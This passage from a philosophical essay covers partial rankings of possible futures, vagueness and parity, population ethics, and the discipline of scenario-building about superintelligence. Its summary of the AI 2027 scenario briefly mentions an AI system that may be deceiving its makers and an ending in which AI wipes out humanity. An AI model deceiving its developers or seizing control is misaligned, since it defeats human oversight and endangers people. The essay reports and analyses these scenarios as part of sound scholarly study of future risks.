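People who cannot rank every pair of futures may still be able to rank some pairs. Suppose they score each future from 0 to 100 for wellbeing and for self-government. As with the totals for continuity and transformation, a future's total is a weighted average of its two scores, but here w is the weight on wellbeing and 1 − w is the weight on self-government.

Nobody can defend an exact value for w, but suppose everyone agrees that it should be between 0.3 and 0.7. (Who counts as "everyone" depends on whose values set the standard.) One future beats another if its total is higher under every weight in that range. Here are four made-up societies:

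| Society | Wellbeing | Self-government | Total if w = 0.3 | Total if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| A | 95 | 20 | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| B | 90 | 65 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 13 | 17 |

It is enough to check the two ends of the range, because the difference between any two totals changes in a straight line as w changes. B beats the present and D loses to it. A has a higher total than the present only if

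20 + 75w > 60 − 10w

which requires w to be more than 8/17, or about 0.47. Some reasonable weights are above that and others are below it, so A is unranked against the present. The result is a *partial ranking*, which puts some pairs in order and leaves others alone.

As with the coffee, raising A's wellbeing from 95 to 96 improves it under every weight but still leaves it unranked against the present, because the improved version has the higher total only if w is more than about 0.465.

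The method can rank two futures even when each is better in some respect. A has more wellbeing than B, but A's total would be higher only if w were above 0.9, so B ranks above A. The method can also show which improvements would matter. Perfect wellbeing would not put A above the present under every weight, since A's total at w = 0.3 would be only 44, but raising its self-government from 20 to 41 would.

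These rankings depend on the range of weights people allow, however. If people ruled out weights below 0.5, A would rank above the present as it stands. If they allowed any weight from 0 to 1, A would no longer rank below B.

### Borderline better

The philosopher John Broome thinks that cases like A are vague. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. One way to analyse a vague word is to list the precise meanings it could reasonably have, which philosophers call its *sharpenings*. One sharpening of "bald" might be having fewer than 10,000 hairs, and another might be having fewer than 20,000. A man is definitely bald if he is bald on every sharpening.

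Broome can treat each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 as a sharpening of "better society", meaning one way to make the phrase precise. B is then definitely better than the present, while A is a borderline case of being better. But on every sharpening except w = 8/17, either A or the present is better. So it is not definitely true that neither is better, and Broome can reject the first premise of the small-improvement argument.

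This shows that vagueness could explain such cases, but not that it does. Broome once argued that vagueness rules out any other explanation. His argument used a "collapsing principle", which says that if A is definitely not better than B, but it isn't definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. For Elson, Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

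Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and he has another argument for vagueness, based on an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France must choose between caring for his mother and trying to reach Britain to join the Free French. As the journey gets safer, the case for leaving should get gradually stronger. Vagueness explains this, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. In the weights example, A has a higher total than the present over about 57 percent of the range, and its improved version does over about 59 percent. If leaving and staying were strictly incomparable, the journey might get safer for a while without changing how they compared. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. He also thinks vagueness best explains where people go wrong when they make a series of such choices and end up worse off.

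Chang replies that people can settle a vague matter by decree, but not a hard comparison. If the actor Jason Statham is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald. But if you can't tell whether banking or interior design would be the better career, deciding to call banking better doesn't settle the question. Similarly, a parliament that fixed w at 0.6 by law would not have shown that A is better than the present. Defenders of the vagueness view suggest that such questions seem open only because so much depends on them. Chang answers with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two finger paintings is more beautiful. An arbitrary decision still doesn't settle the question, even though almost nothing depends on it.

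She seems right about the parliament. But people may resist a decree about "better" because they use the word to argue about what to value, and that could be true even if the word has no precise meaning.

### Mozart and the bad sculptors

Chang herself thinks the options in these cases are comparable, even though neither is better. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, and they worked in such different arts that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that such a small difference in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line,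 and so on back to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equal, there must be a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

Critics have compared this argument to the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The example of the weights raises a similar doubt. If we lower A's wellbeing one point at a time, A is still unranked against the present at 68 but loses under every weight at 67, so one point does make the difference. Chang could reply that the sharp ends of the range are artificial, since nobody thinks 0.3 is a reasonable weight but 0.299 is not. That is a fair reply, but someone who thinks the cases are vague would say the same.

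Derek Parfit defended a related view, that some things are only imprecisely equal, and he held that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one future as better than another if you are rationally required to prefer it, and two futures as on a par if you may rationally prefer either. The range of weights fits this definition too. Someone who sets w at 0.4 may prefer the present, someone who sets it at 0.6 may prefer A, and neither is making a mistake.

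The same partial ranking can represent ignorance, vagueness or parity. On all three views, B is better than the present and D is worse. A superintelligence might find the right weight if one exists and people just don't know it, but if the case is vague or the two societies are on a par, there is no hidden ranking to find.

### Apples, oranges and machines

In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* (2025), a summary of his article in the journal *AI & Society*, McCay argues that incomparable values could also be a problem for AI itself. He suggests that work involving such values, as when lawyers weigh justice against efficiency, may be slower to automate fully. He also argues that a system that could not resolve such conflicts rationally might be only "super-ish", not truly superintelligent. Finally, he claims that it is hard to make a system act on human values if it has to choose between outcomes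 it can't compare on a shared scale.

The second claim depends on what resolving a conflict means. If two options really are incomparable, a system that fails to say which is better hasn't missed anything, because there is no ranking for it or a human judge to find. Confidently picking one would be a mistake. McCay's third claim is more worrying, because a system trained to maximise a single score will rank every pair of outcomes, including pairs that have no ranking. He suggests building models that recognise when they face a choice between incomparable options, and using a kind of Turing test to see how well they handle it.

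In 2026 McCay followed this up with a proposal for *An incommensurability benchmark*, since models may be getting better at such choices. The benchmark would be difficult to score because the hard cases have no agreed answers, but it could at least test for consistency. If a model says two societies are impossible to rank, then ranks one above the other after a small improvement such as better coffee, it is probably not applying the idea of incommensurability consistently.

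A reader of McCay's summary objects that people already trade such values against each other whenever they act under risk. A father who drives his daughter to a music lesson exposes her to a small risk of death. If her life and her music can't be compared, it seems he has no rational way to decide whether to drive her. Almost every action carries some such risk, so people who treated these values as incomparable could hardly do anything.

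The objection shows that people cannot avoid such trades, but not that they have an exact rate of exchange. Suppose a woman would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for £100 but refuse a one-in-ten-thousand risk for the same money. Her choices suggest that she values her life at between £1 million and £100 million, and she may have no settled view within that range. The range is still enough to decide whether most car journeys are worth the risk. She would be paralysed only if she could never act without a complete ranking, and there are reasonable ways to choose without one.

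The same reader also argues that if you are unsure whether two values are comparable, you may as well act as if they are, because if they aren't, you have no reason to choose either way. But assuming that an exact rate of exchange exists doesn't tell you what it is. Also, when two options are on a par, you have reasons to choose each of them, which is different from having no reason at all.

### More people, slightly worse lives

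Ranking populations raises a further problem. Parfit imagined at least ten billion people who all have excellent lives. A much larger population with slightly less good lives might well be better, and a still larger one with slightly less good lives again might be better than that. If "better than" is transitive, the last population in a series of such improvements is better than the first. After enough steps, this means that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original one, whose lives are all excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It would become a practical matter if superintelligence let people create trillions of digital minds.

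Chang and others avoid the conclusion by saying that at some step the larger population is on a par with the smaller one rather than better. This works only if the two stay on a par no matter how many people are added to the larger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang admits that parity doesn't usually work this way, since a big enough raise can make one of two careers better, but she thinks it could in this case.

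The philosopher Larry Temkin prefers to question transitivity. Two billion very good lives may be better than one billion slightly better lives, and three billion slightly worse lives may be better than the two billion, even though the one billion are better than the three billion. He also argues that an outcome's value can depend on what we compare it with. If he is right, nobody can give a society one fixed score and use it in every comparison, as the table of societies does. A partial ranking based on weights cannot produce Temkin's cycles, because if one future beats a second under every weight, and the second beats a third under every weight, the first also beats the third.

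Most philosophers are reluctant to give up transitivity. Someone who preferred B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a little for each exchange and end up back where they started with less money. Temkin thinks sensible people could avoid this. But even people who find his cyclic rankings unbelievable have to reject something else that seems obvious, or accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

Both ideas challenge longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do. Longtermists often compare options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a government can either save 10 million lives for certain or create a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 100 trillion good lives. The second option has an expected value of 100 million lives, so it seems ten times as good. But if the options are on a par, the government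 may reasonably choose either. If Temkin is right, this way of calculating may itself be mistaken. His doubts are greatest about comparisons between huge populations, the comparisons longtermists rely on most.

But parity is a weaker defense against such arguments than it seems. If one of two options on a par improves enough, it normally becomes the better one, and a longtermist can keep raising the number of future lives. A critic who still rejects the argument has to say that no number would ever be large enough, which is a much stronger claim than that the two options are hard to compare.

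### A very small island

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series, shows most clearly how much depends on having a complete ranking. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as the best feasible one, and liken that range to a very small, uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to reach.

They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1), as MacAskill did in his argument for improving the futures in which humanity survives. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, meaning that having it for certain is better than a gamble with equal chances of extinction and the best feasible future. The best feasible future is what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile, rather than a perfect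 future.

One candidate for a mostly great future is called *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, hardly any animal suffers, and nature has recovered. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* admits that intuition strongly favours having this for certain over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction, but argues that the intuition is wrong, for two main reasons.

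A future can lose most of its value through a flaw that nobody living in it notices. Society might treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. Filling the galaxy with blissful beings that know and love nothing could be a terrible mistake, but so could choosing not to create them, depending on what makes a life go well. Often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

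To show how much a single flaw could cost, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. If there are five factors and each scores 0.5, the product is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent of the maximum. This is also the average result if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and they are all independent. In that case three quarters of futures score below about 0.034, and fewer than one in a thousand score above 0.5.

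These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the value of a future were the average of the five factors instead of their product, half of all futures would score above 0.5. The figures also assume that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about other things. If all five factors always had the same score, the average product would be about 17 percent instead of 3 percent. Multiplying also means that success in one area can hardly make up for failure in another. That seems right for a society of scholars who are tortured, but less so for a society of happy people who are rather alike.

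The second reason comes from a survey of moral theories. Some imply that value grows in proportion to the resources used well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on these theories a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would have about one twenty-billionth of the value it could have had. Other theories put a ceiling on value, but if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

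If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low, a good society might get close to it. The result then depends on how the theory counts bad things. Suppose it adds up goods and bads separately, with a ceiling for each, and one solar system of common-sense utopia gets halfway to the ceiling on goods. One solar system of equally weighty bads then gets halfway to the ceiling on bads. So a civilisation spread over 10²² solar systems would fail to be mostly great if just one of them contained that much suffering.

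A future can more easily count as mostly great on theories that subtract the bads before applying the ceiling, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find these theories implausible. Such a theory implies that a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by good things elsewhere, would become mostly great if one happy solar system were added.

### Futures worse than extinction

The simple model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so its result can never be negative and every future counts as at least as good as extinction. But a civilisation that spread suffering animals or tormented digital minds across the galaxy could be far worse than extinction. Letting the factors go below zero would not solve the problem, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a society that failed terribly in two ways would count as a success. The omission matters because, if many futures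 are worse than extinction, efforts to give humanity more power or help it spread could do harm.

The criticism applies to the model, not the whole essay. Elsewhere, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss theories on which the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, and point out that such theories can easily imply that extinction would be better than taking the risk.

The gambles in *No Easy Eutopia* also require that, for any two prospects, either one is better or the two are equally good. In a note, the paper calls this "a very substantive assumption" and leaves it to others to work out what follows if it is badly wrong. The paper accepts that it is not unreasonable to think some outcomes are incomparable.

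If we treat B, one of the four made-up societies, as the best feasible future and give extinction a total of 0, the present is worth 79 percent of the best future when w is 0.3 and 64 percent when w is 0.7. A is worth 59 percent when w is 0.3 and 88 percent when w is 0.7. Neither the present nor A has a single score, but we can still conclude that both are mostly great and both fall short of 90 percent, whatever the weight.

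Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion would partly hold. A future would be definitely close to the best only if it scored highly under every reasonable weighting, so there might be even fewer such futures than they think. But it would be harder to show that a future definitely falls far short, because it would have to score badly under every reasonable weighting. Common-sense utopia might then be neither definitely close to the best nor definitely far short of it.

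They run into a similar problem when they try to combine complete moral theories. They compare a cautious option with a bold one. The cautious option gives a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and splits the rest between extinction and a near-best future. The bold option gives a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. To average across the theories, they have to put them on one scale. If the gap between extinction and the best future is the same size on every theory, the cautious option is far better. If they instead match the theories pair by pair, another method they consider plausible, the bold option looks far better.

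## What discipline does long-range scenario-building need?

Common-sense utopia and the four made-up societies came with their main features already specified. In practice, someone must describe a future before anyone can rank it, and even a careful ranking is worth very little if the futures are badly imagined. The usual tool for describing them is the *scenario*, a description of a hypothetical sequence of events that leads to some situation.

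### What scenarios are for

Herman Kahn, who co-wrote *The Year 2000*, had used scenarios to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. There were no such wars to learn from. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) suggests that invented cases can partly make up for a shortage of real ones, and calls the scenario a device for "stimulating and disciplining the imagination".

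It stimulates by countering what he calls carry-over thinking, in which everyone agrees that 2000 can't be like 1965 and then plans as if it will be. It disciplines by making the writer deal with details that are easy to skip in the abstract. For example, a writer describing an ordinary Tuesday in a world where superintelligence has made everybody rich must decide who owns the machines and how anybody else gets paid.

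Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, quote two questions that Kahn and Wiener thought a scenario should answer. How exactly could a given situation come about, step by step? And what could somebody do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along?

Critics complained that scenarios could be dangerously far from reality. Kahn replied that a scenario is not a prediction, that nobody can be certain what is far from a reality that hasn't happened yet, and that even a bad scenario is useful if discussing it shows people why it is unrealistic. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help anyone tell a good scenario from a bad one. If events can't refute a scenario, people need another way to find fault with it.

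Part of the discipline is separating what is still open from what is already determined. Planners at the oil company Shell did this when they took up scenarios, after using a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Pierre Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened but whose effects have yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, flooding will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week after the rain. According to Farber and Lakhtakia, predetermined elements should appear in every scenario, and the scenarios should differ over whatever is both most important and most uncertain.

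### Learning from what you made up

A writer invents everything in an imagined world, so it is not obvious how they could learn from it. The philosopher Amy Kind argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016) that they can if they constrain what they imagine by facts about the real world. Kind proposes two constraints, according to *Body Schema* (Fogel, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on her account. The *reality constraint* requires people to imagine the world as it is, except for whatever they have decided to change. The *change constraint* requires them to follow through all the consequences of that change and to add nothing else.

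Suppose Tom imagines putting on the suit he keeps at work and leaving at five past four to meet a friend. He threw the suit away weeks ago, so he has broken the reality constraint, though he may still learn whether he will be on time. A student who writes 1,000 words in three hours imagines that a better laptop and one more hour a day would raise her output to 5,000. She knows her present situation well enough, but she has broken the change constraint. As Fogel says, people can learn something from imaginings that fall short of the ideal, and they learn more the better those imaginings meet both constraints.

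Scenario writers can often meet the reality constraint, because they know a great deal about the present. The change constraint is much harder to meet, because it requires them to know what follows from something that has never happened. Kinberg and Levy point out in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* that people make mistakes even about simple physical events. Many expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, when it flies straight. In one experiment on judging the masses of colliding objects, people were right up to 95 percent of the time when both objects were moving, but sometimes less than 30 percent of the time when one began at rest. They presumably didn't notice that this small change in the set-up had made their judgement unreliable.

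In *How Imagination Gives Rise to Knowledge*, Kind cites the inventor Nikola Tesla as someone whose extraordinary visual imagination gave him reasons for his beliefs as well as new ideas. Kinberg and Levy doubt even this case. But Tesla could at least test a motor by building it, whereas nobody can test a scenario about 2046 that way.

Kinberg and Levy also argue that when constraints on imagination do produce knowledge, that knowledge doesn't come from the imagination in any distinctive way. This suggests that a vivid picture of life after superintelligence deserves only as much trust as the beliefs about economics, technology and people that went into it, and readers can examine those beliefs one by one.

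Strict constraints can also block useful ideas. Stuart's *The Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination* recalls that Einstein imagined travelling beside a beam of light, which no one could survive or see, and that this helped to inspire special relativity. If he had allowed himself only accurate pictures, he would have had to stop at once. Kind's *Imagination is a powerful tool*, an essay for a general audience, suggests that different uses of imagination need different limits. Novelists may do best with hardly any, but a government deciding whether to permit superintelligence needs tight ones, at least by the time it starts to believe what it has imagined.

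### Changing the values too

Futurists tend to break the change constraint when they think about values. Danaher complains in *Axiological Futurism* that they expect enormous changes in technology but hold human values, often those of one culture, more or less fixed. This could make them too pessimistic, if they overlook good futures built on other values, or too optimistic.

To correct this, Danaher proposes mapping the full range of possible value systems. He divides a value system into four parts: what is good or bad, whose good counts, how these things rank, and how people should respond to them, for example by producing as much of a good as possible or by protecting what already exists.

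The space of possible value systems is enormous. The ten familiar goods on Danaher's list can be ranked by importance in 3,628,800 ways, and that figure leaves out the question of whether animals or machines count morally.

One method is to work out the different forms a single value can take. Christian List and Laura Valentini noticed that some theories of political freedom object only to actual interference in people's lives, while others also object to possible interference. Some theories count all interference, and others only the unjustified kind. Together, these distinctions give four conceptions of freedom. Suppose a superintelligent system could overrule anyone at any moment but never does. Its subjects are free if only actual interference counts, but unfree if possible interference counts too. A scenario writer who used only one conception of freedom would miss this disagreement.

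To find the causes of change, Danaher also recommends histories such as Morris's, comparisons between living societies, and experiments. Japan generally accepts robots more readily than most Western societies do, so studying it may give hints about places where robots are still rare. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an accident, and their answers differed between cultures. Danaher admits that even this large experiment covers only one technology and one kind of dilemma.

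Danaher tries out the approach with a triangle. Its corners represent societies that rely mainly on the intelligence of individuals, of groups, or of machines, and each has values that protect and encourage its own kind of intelligence. Real societies fall somewhere inside the triangle. The model makes it easy to ask what would happen to respect for individual talent if machines solved most problems. But it explains nearly everything by one cause, which comes close to the narrow framing he warns others against.

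### Realistic possibilities

Most possible futures are not worth exploring. Danaher gives the example of a society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster asks what exactly is wrong with this scenario. Nothing we know strictly rules it out, but we have no evidence for it either. A *realistic possibility* is one that our knowledge does not exclude and that has some positive evidence behind it, either a precedent or a well-understood mechanism that would bring it about.

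Requiring a precedent for every event in a scenario would rule out much of what makes superintelligence worth thinking about. Kahn warned against limiting future events to those that history has shown to be possible, and remarked that someone who knew no history might not believe any of it. The test is less conservative if it also accepts events that a known mechanism could produce. In 1939 no single bomb had ever destroyed a city, but an atomic bomb was a realistic possibility because physicists knew how a chain reaction might release the energy in uranium. The same bomb would have failed the test in 1900, yet people later built it. Failing the test therefore shows only that nobody yet has a reason to expect an event.

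The test can also be too easy to pass, because we can find a precedent for any change if we describe it vaguely enough. Even the knee-scratchers resemble people absorbed in other small pleasures. No society has let machines choose people's spouses, but in many societies parents have chosen them. That counts as a precedent only if the machines would have whatever made people accept their parents' choice, such as a stake in the family's future.

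Nobody can describe radically new values in advance, as MacIntyre's story of the wheel suggests, so a scenario can't include them. The writer should say that they are missing, because otherwise the scenario would look more complete than it is.

Hopster's other amendment comes from climate research. The UN's climate panel had called a breakdown of the Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but planners still need to consider it because it would do so much harm. Some climate scientists therefore write "storylines", which follow one dangerous chain of events without giving it a probability. Hopster advises anyone who studies future values for practical purposes to start similarly, by asking which changes would do the most harm, and then to check whether those changes are realistic. Engineers can then build things that people can adapt if one of those changes occurs.

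This advice is good for an engineer but incomplete for a voter. Anyone comparing the present with life after superintelligence needs to imagine the good outcomes as carefully as the bad, because almost any change looks unwise if you consider only the disasters it might bring.

### The price of detail

Scenarios have the same weakness as Hanson's long chains of inference. Eight independent steps with an 80 percent chance each have only about a 17 percent chance of all happening. In practice, earlier steps may make later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80 percent chance, and each later step has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 56 percent chance. It still can't be more likely than its least likely step. A writer therefore has to ask how likely each step is given the ones before it.

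Readers often mistakenly judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations. The second forecast can't be more probable, because whenever it comes true the first does too. Yet the forecasters who saw it gave, on average, a probability about three times as high.

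The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to picture, and people seem to take a coherent story to be a likely one. Some psychologists reply that people in such experiments misread the short option as ruling out the extra detail. That explanation is less convincing here, since each forecaster saw only one version.

*Imaginative restraint* means limiting the detail and confidence of an imagined future to what the evidence supports. Kahn's advice is compatible with this, although it seems to conflict. He thought that working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases in detail could be very helpful, but he wanted the detail as a way of finding problems, and a writer can use it for that without believing it. A scenario may name the members of a family and describe their kitchen, as long as nobody treats these details as evidence.

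### Ten Earths

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, show how far a systematic method can go. They want to know what signs of technology astronomers should look for on distant planets, and they use the Earth of a thousand years from now as a model. The technosphere is, roughly, the whole physical infrastructure of human technology. They began with every combination of a few very general features and then cut the number down:

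| Stage | What the researchers did | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Social inputs | Combined two kinds of economy, four of politics and two of society | 16 |
| Technical inputs | Combined five features, such as how far technology has spread and whether anyone plans it | 360 |
| All inputs | Paired every social combination with every technical one | 5,760 |
| Consistency | Rejected combinations containing features that clash | 33 |
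| Compatibility | Rejected pairs whose guiding myths do not fit together | 16 |
| Merging | Grouped scenarios that were very similar | 10 |

They then built a world for each of the ten. Claude, an AI model, drafted a description of a few hundred words, and the researchers corrected and extended it. They decided how many people lived on each planet and how those people met nine basic needs, including protection, affection and freedom. They used this to work out how much land went to farms and cities, and from that what a distant telescope might see.

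The scenarios range from a world of 400 million people living with simple tools to one in which sentient AI has left Earth and rebuilt much of the solar system. Only the second grows at nearly 1 percent a year, the rate the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed in 1964 when he predicted civilisations that use all the energy of their star. In three scenarios, Earth's air looks just as it did before farming, although technology has spread across the solar system. An astronomer who saw such a planet might detect life but miss the civilisation. This is the kind of discovery Kahn hoped for, because it came from working through details that nobody had thought important.

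Haqq-Misra and colleagues call all ten scenarios plausible and decline to say which are more probable. Radio signals leak in nine of the ten, but they warn that this doesn't mean 90 percent of civilisations would leak them.

The filtering is more open to question than the stories. Only three social combinations survived it, and only one includes abundance, combined with power shared by everyone and a society without strong hierarchy. The researchers therefore discarded abundance under the rule of a few before writing any stories, though it is one of the things people fear most from superintelligence. The method also varies institutions much more than values. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that worldviews can change, and they give each scenario a guiding myth, such as "Wild West" or "Golden Age". But they assume that the nine basic needs stay the same for a thousand years, and readers can learn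 little from such a short phrase about what people in that world would be ashamed of.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario about superintelligence, *AI 2027*, covers a much shorter span. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people.

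In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate AI research. China steals one of its models. A leak then reveals that the newest system may be deceiving its makers, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, and the AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other it slows down and builds AI that obeys, which leaves a few people with extraordinary power over a very rich world. (This is the combination that the technosphere study filtered out.)

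*AI 2027* answers Kahn and Wiener's two questions well, because readers can see how each event leads to the next and where someone could have acted differently. It varies the speed of research, the honesty of the AI systems, the balance between America and China, and who ends up in control.

Customs and values change much less. By the middle of 2027, a tenth of Americans, mostly young, think of an AI as a close friend, but the story doesn't follow what this does to friendship. In the gentler ending, people have robots, basic incomes and cures for many diseases, and a Manhattan penthouse is still a prize that most can't afford. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that humanity could become a society of superconsumers and ask whether there should be a public debate about alternatives, but soon move on to the settlement of space. The strangest values are in the other ending, where the AI keeps human-like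 creatures that resemble the miners who lived to dig. They sit in offices all day and approve of everything the AI does.

None of this is a serious fault in a warning about losing control of AI. A few years may be too short for customs to change much, and Kokotajlo and colleagues had better evidence about computing power than about friendship. But a reader who used the gentler ending to decide whether life after superintelligence would be good would mostly be judging present-day life with better medicine. The story's vividness is also a poor guide to its probability. When they published it, several of its writers thought events would probably take longer than the title suggests.

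### Who does the imagining?

*AI 2027* is mostly about AI companies and the American and Chinese governments, which its writers knew best. Some critics think such scenarios reveal more about the people who imagine them than about AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, puts survival first. The investor Marc Andreessen puts growth first and regards regulators as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms that AI already causes, wants technology to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three present the path of technology as fixed, and so narrow the range of policies people consider.

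They make a good case that each text reflects its writers' values, since the three disagree even about what would count as a better future. Their charge of fatalism is weaker. They examine only one text from each group. By their own account, the first group wants an "off switch" for AI and the third thinks people can refuse harmful systems, and neither idea makes sense if the future is fixed.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues more harshly that speculation about superintelligence draws on science fiction and serves the AI industry. Grba also complains that well-known writers on AI treat human interests as if they were much the same everywhere and easy to reconcile. A writer's motives don't show that a scenario is false, but they may explain which questions the writer never asked. Someone who has always lived among ambitious engineers might not think to ask whether ambition would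 survive.

Danaher sees a similar weakness in writers who work alone. George Orwell's *1984* and Dave Eggers's *The Circle* follow surveillance to its limit but leave other technologies in the background. Danaher recommends groups drawn from several disciplines, whose members first produce ideas separately, then criticise one another's, and finally agree on a result. Groups also have faults. Some members can dominate the discussion, and people from different disciplines can still miss the same things if they share an outlook.

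Real differences of outlook would probably help more. Danaher cites the philosopher Owen Flanagan's observation that Buddhist communities usually play down the value of the individual self, which Western liberals prize. A liberal might write a future of merged minds as a horror story, while a Buddhist co-author, even one who also disliked that future, would be more likely to ask exactly what its people had lost.

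### A family in Leeds

Suppose someone wants to imagine family life in Leeds in 2046, on the assumption that superintelligence arrives soon and stays under human control. A short scenario might go like this:

Hannah and Tom live with their daughter Edie, who is six, and Hannah's mother, who is 81 and used to work in an office. Neither parent has a job, and the family lives on a payment from the government. An AI tutor has helped look after Edie since she was born. When Hannah once treated a fever without consulting the tutor, her friends were shocked. Nobody has asked whether Edie's parents are married, or which of them she is biologically related to. Hannah is looking forward to the Handing-Over, a ceremony on Edie's seventh birthday at which she and Tom will promise never to overrule the tutor again.

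In the table below, a claim is *supported* if there is good evidence for it whether or not the rest of the story comes true. It is *conditional* if a known mechanism or precedent makes it realistic given certain assumptions, and *invented* if it rests only on the writer's assertion.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some people of 81 remember office work | Supported | They are about 61 now, and barring a catastrophe many will live that long |
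| Nobody minds whether Edie's parents are married | Supported | Illegitimacy has already lost its stigma in England, though the stigma could return |
| Neither parent has a job | Conditional | Machines must do the work more cheaply, and no law may reserve jobs for people |
| The government supports the family | Conditional | Governments already pay pensions, but they might stop if they no longer needed the public |
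| Hannah's friends are shocked about the fever | Conditional | Better advice changes what counts as negligence, provided nearly everyone has it |
| Nobody minds about biological descent | Conditional | Farming societies cared partly because property passed down family lines, and families may have less to pass on |
| The family holds a Handing-Over | Invented | Many societies mark stages of childhood, but nothing points to this ceremony or this age |
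| Hannah looks forward to it | Invented | Nobody knows how she would feel |

If the four conditional claims have chances of 60, 70, 50 and 40 percent, each given the ones before, the chance that all four come true is only about 8 percent. Including the ceremony would lower it further. This family's life as a whole is too unlikely to plan for, but people can usefully argue about each claim separately.

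The invented claims are the most likely to determine whether a reader likes this future. If the last sentence said that Hannah was dreading the ceremony, the same household would seem much sadder, though the evidence would be the same. A reader who finds the Handing-Over repugnant may resist imagining that Hannah is right to welcome it, and conclude instead that somebody has brainwashed her.

The story also leaves open whether the tutor's own interests count. A writer using Danaher's list of the parts of a value system would try both possibilities. If the tutor's interests don't count, replacing it is like changing the car, but if they do, it is like sending Edie's grandmother away.

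Following Hopster, the writer should also ask how such an arrangement could do harm. Whoever controls the tutors could use them to raise a generation with values that suit a government or a company, because a tutor like Edie's is with a child all her life. The American and Canadian governments attempted something similar when they sent Native children to boarding schools meant to replace their languages and customs. This danger doesn't depend on the ceremony or on whether Tom has a job.

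Finally, the table has no row for anything radically new that Edie's generation might come to value, though Edie might consider it the most important thing in her life.

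## How can people choose among futures they can only partly compare?

Voters who cannot rank most futures against the present can at least start from judgements that people with very different outlooks share. For example, readers could disagree about whether to envy Hannah and Tom, but they would agree not to envy them if the tutor tortured Edie every night.

### Where most outlooks agree

MacAskill thinks that even people who give consequences almost no role in ethics need some way to say that torturing a trillion people is worse than leaving a billion somewhat unhappy. A few people might reject this. A very strict philosopher could hold that torture is always wrong but that no outcome, taken as a whole, is better or worse than another. A sadist might enjoy the prospect of the torture. The villager might believe that God torments countless sinners forever and is right to do so. He would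 agree that their torment is terrible for them, but not that the universe would be better without it.

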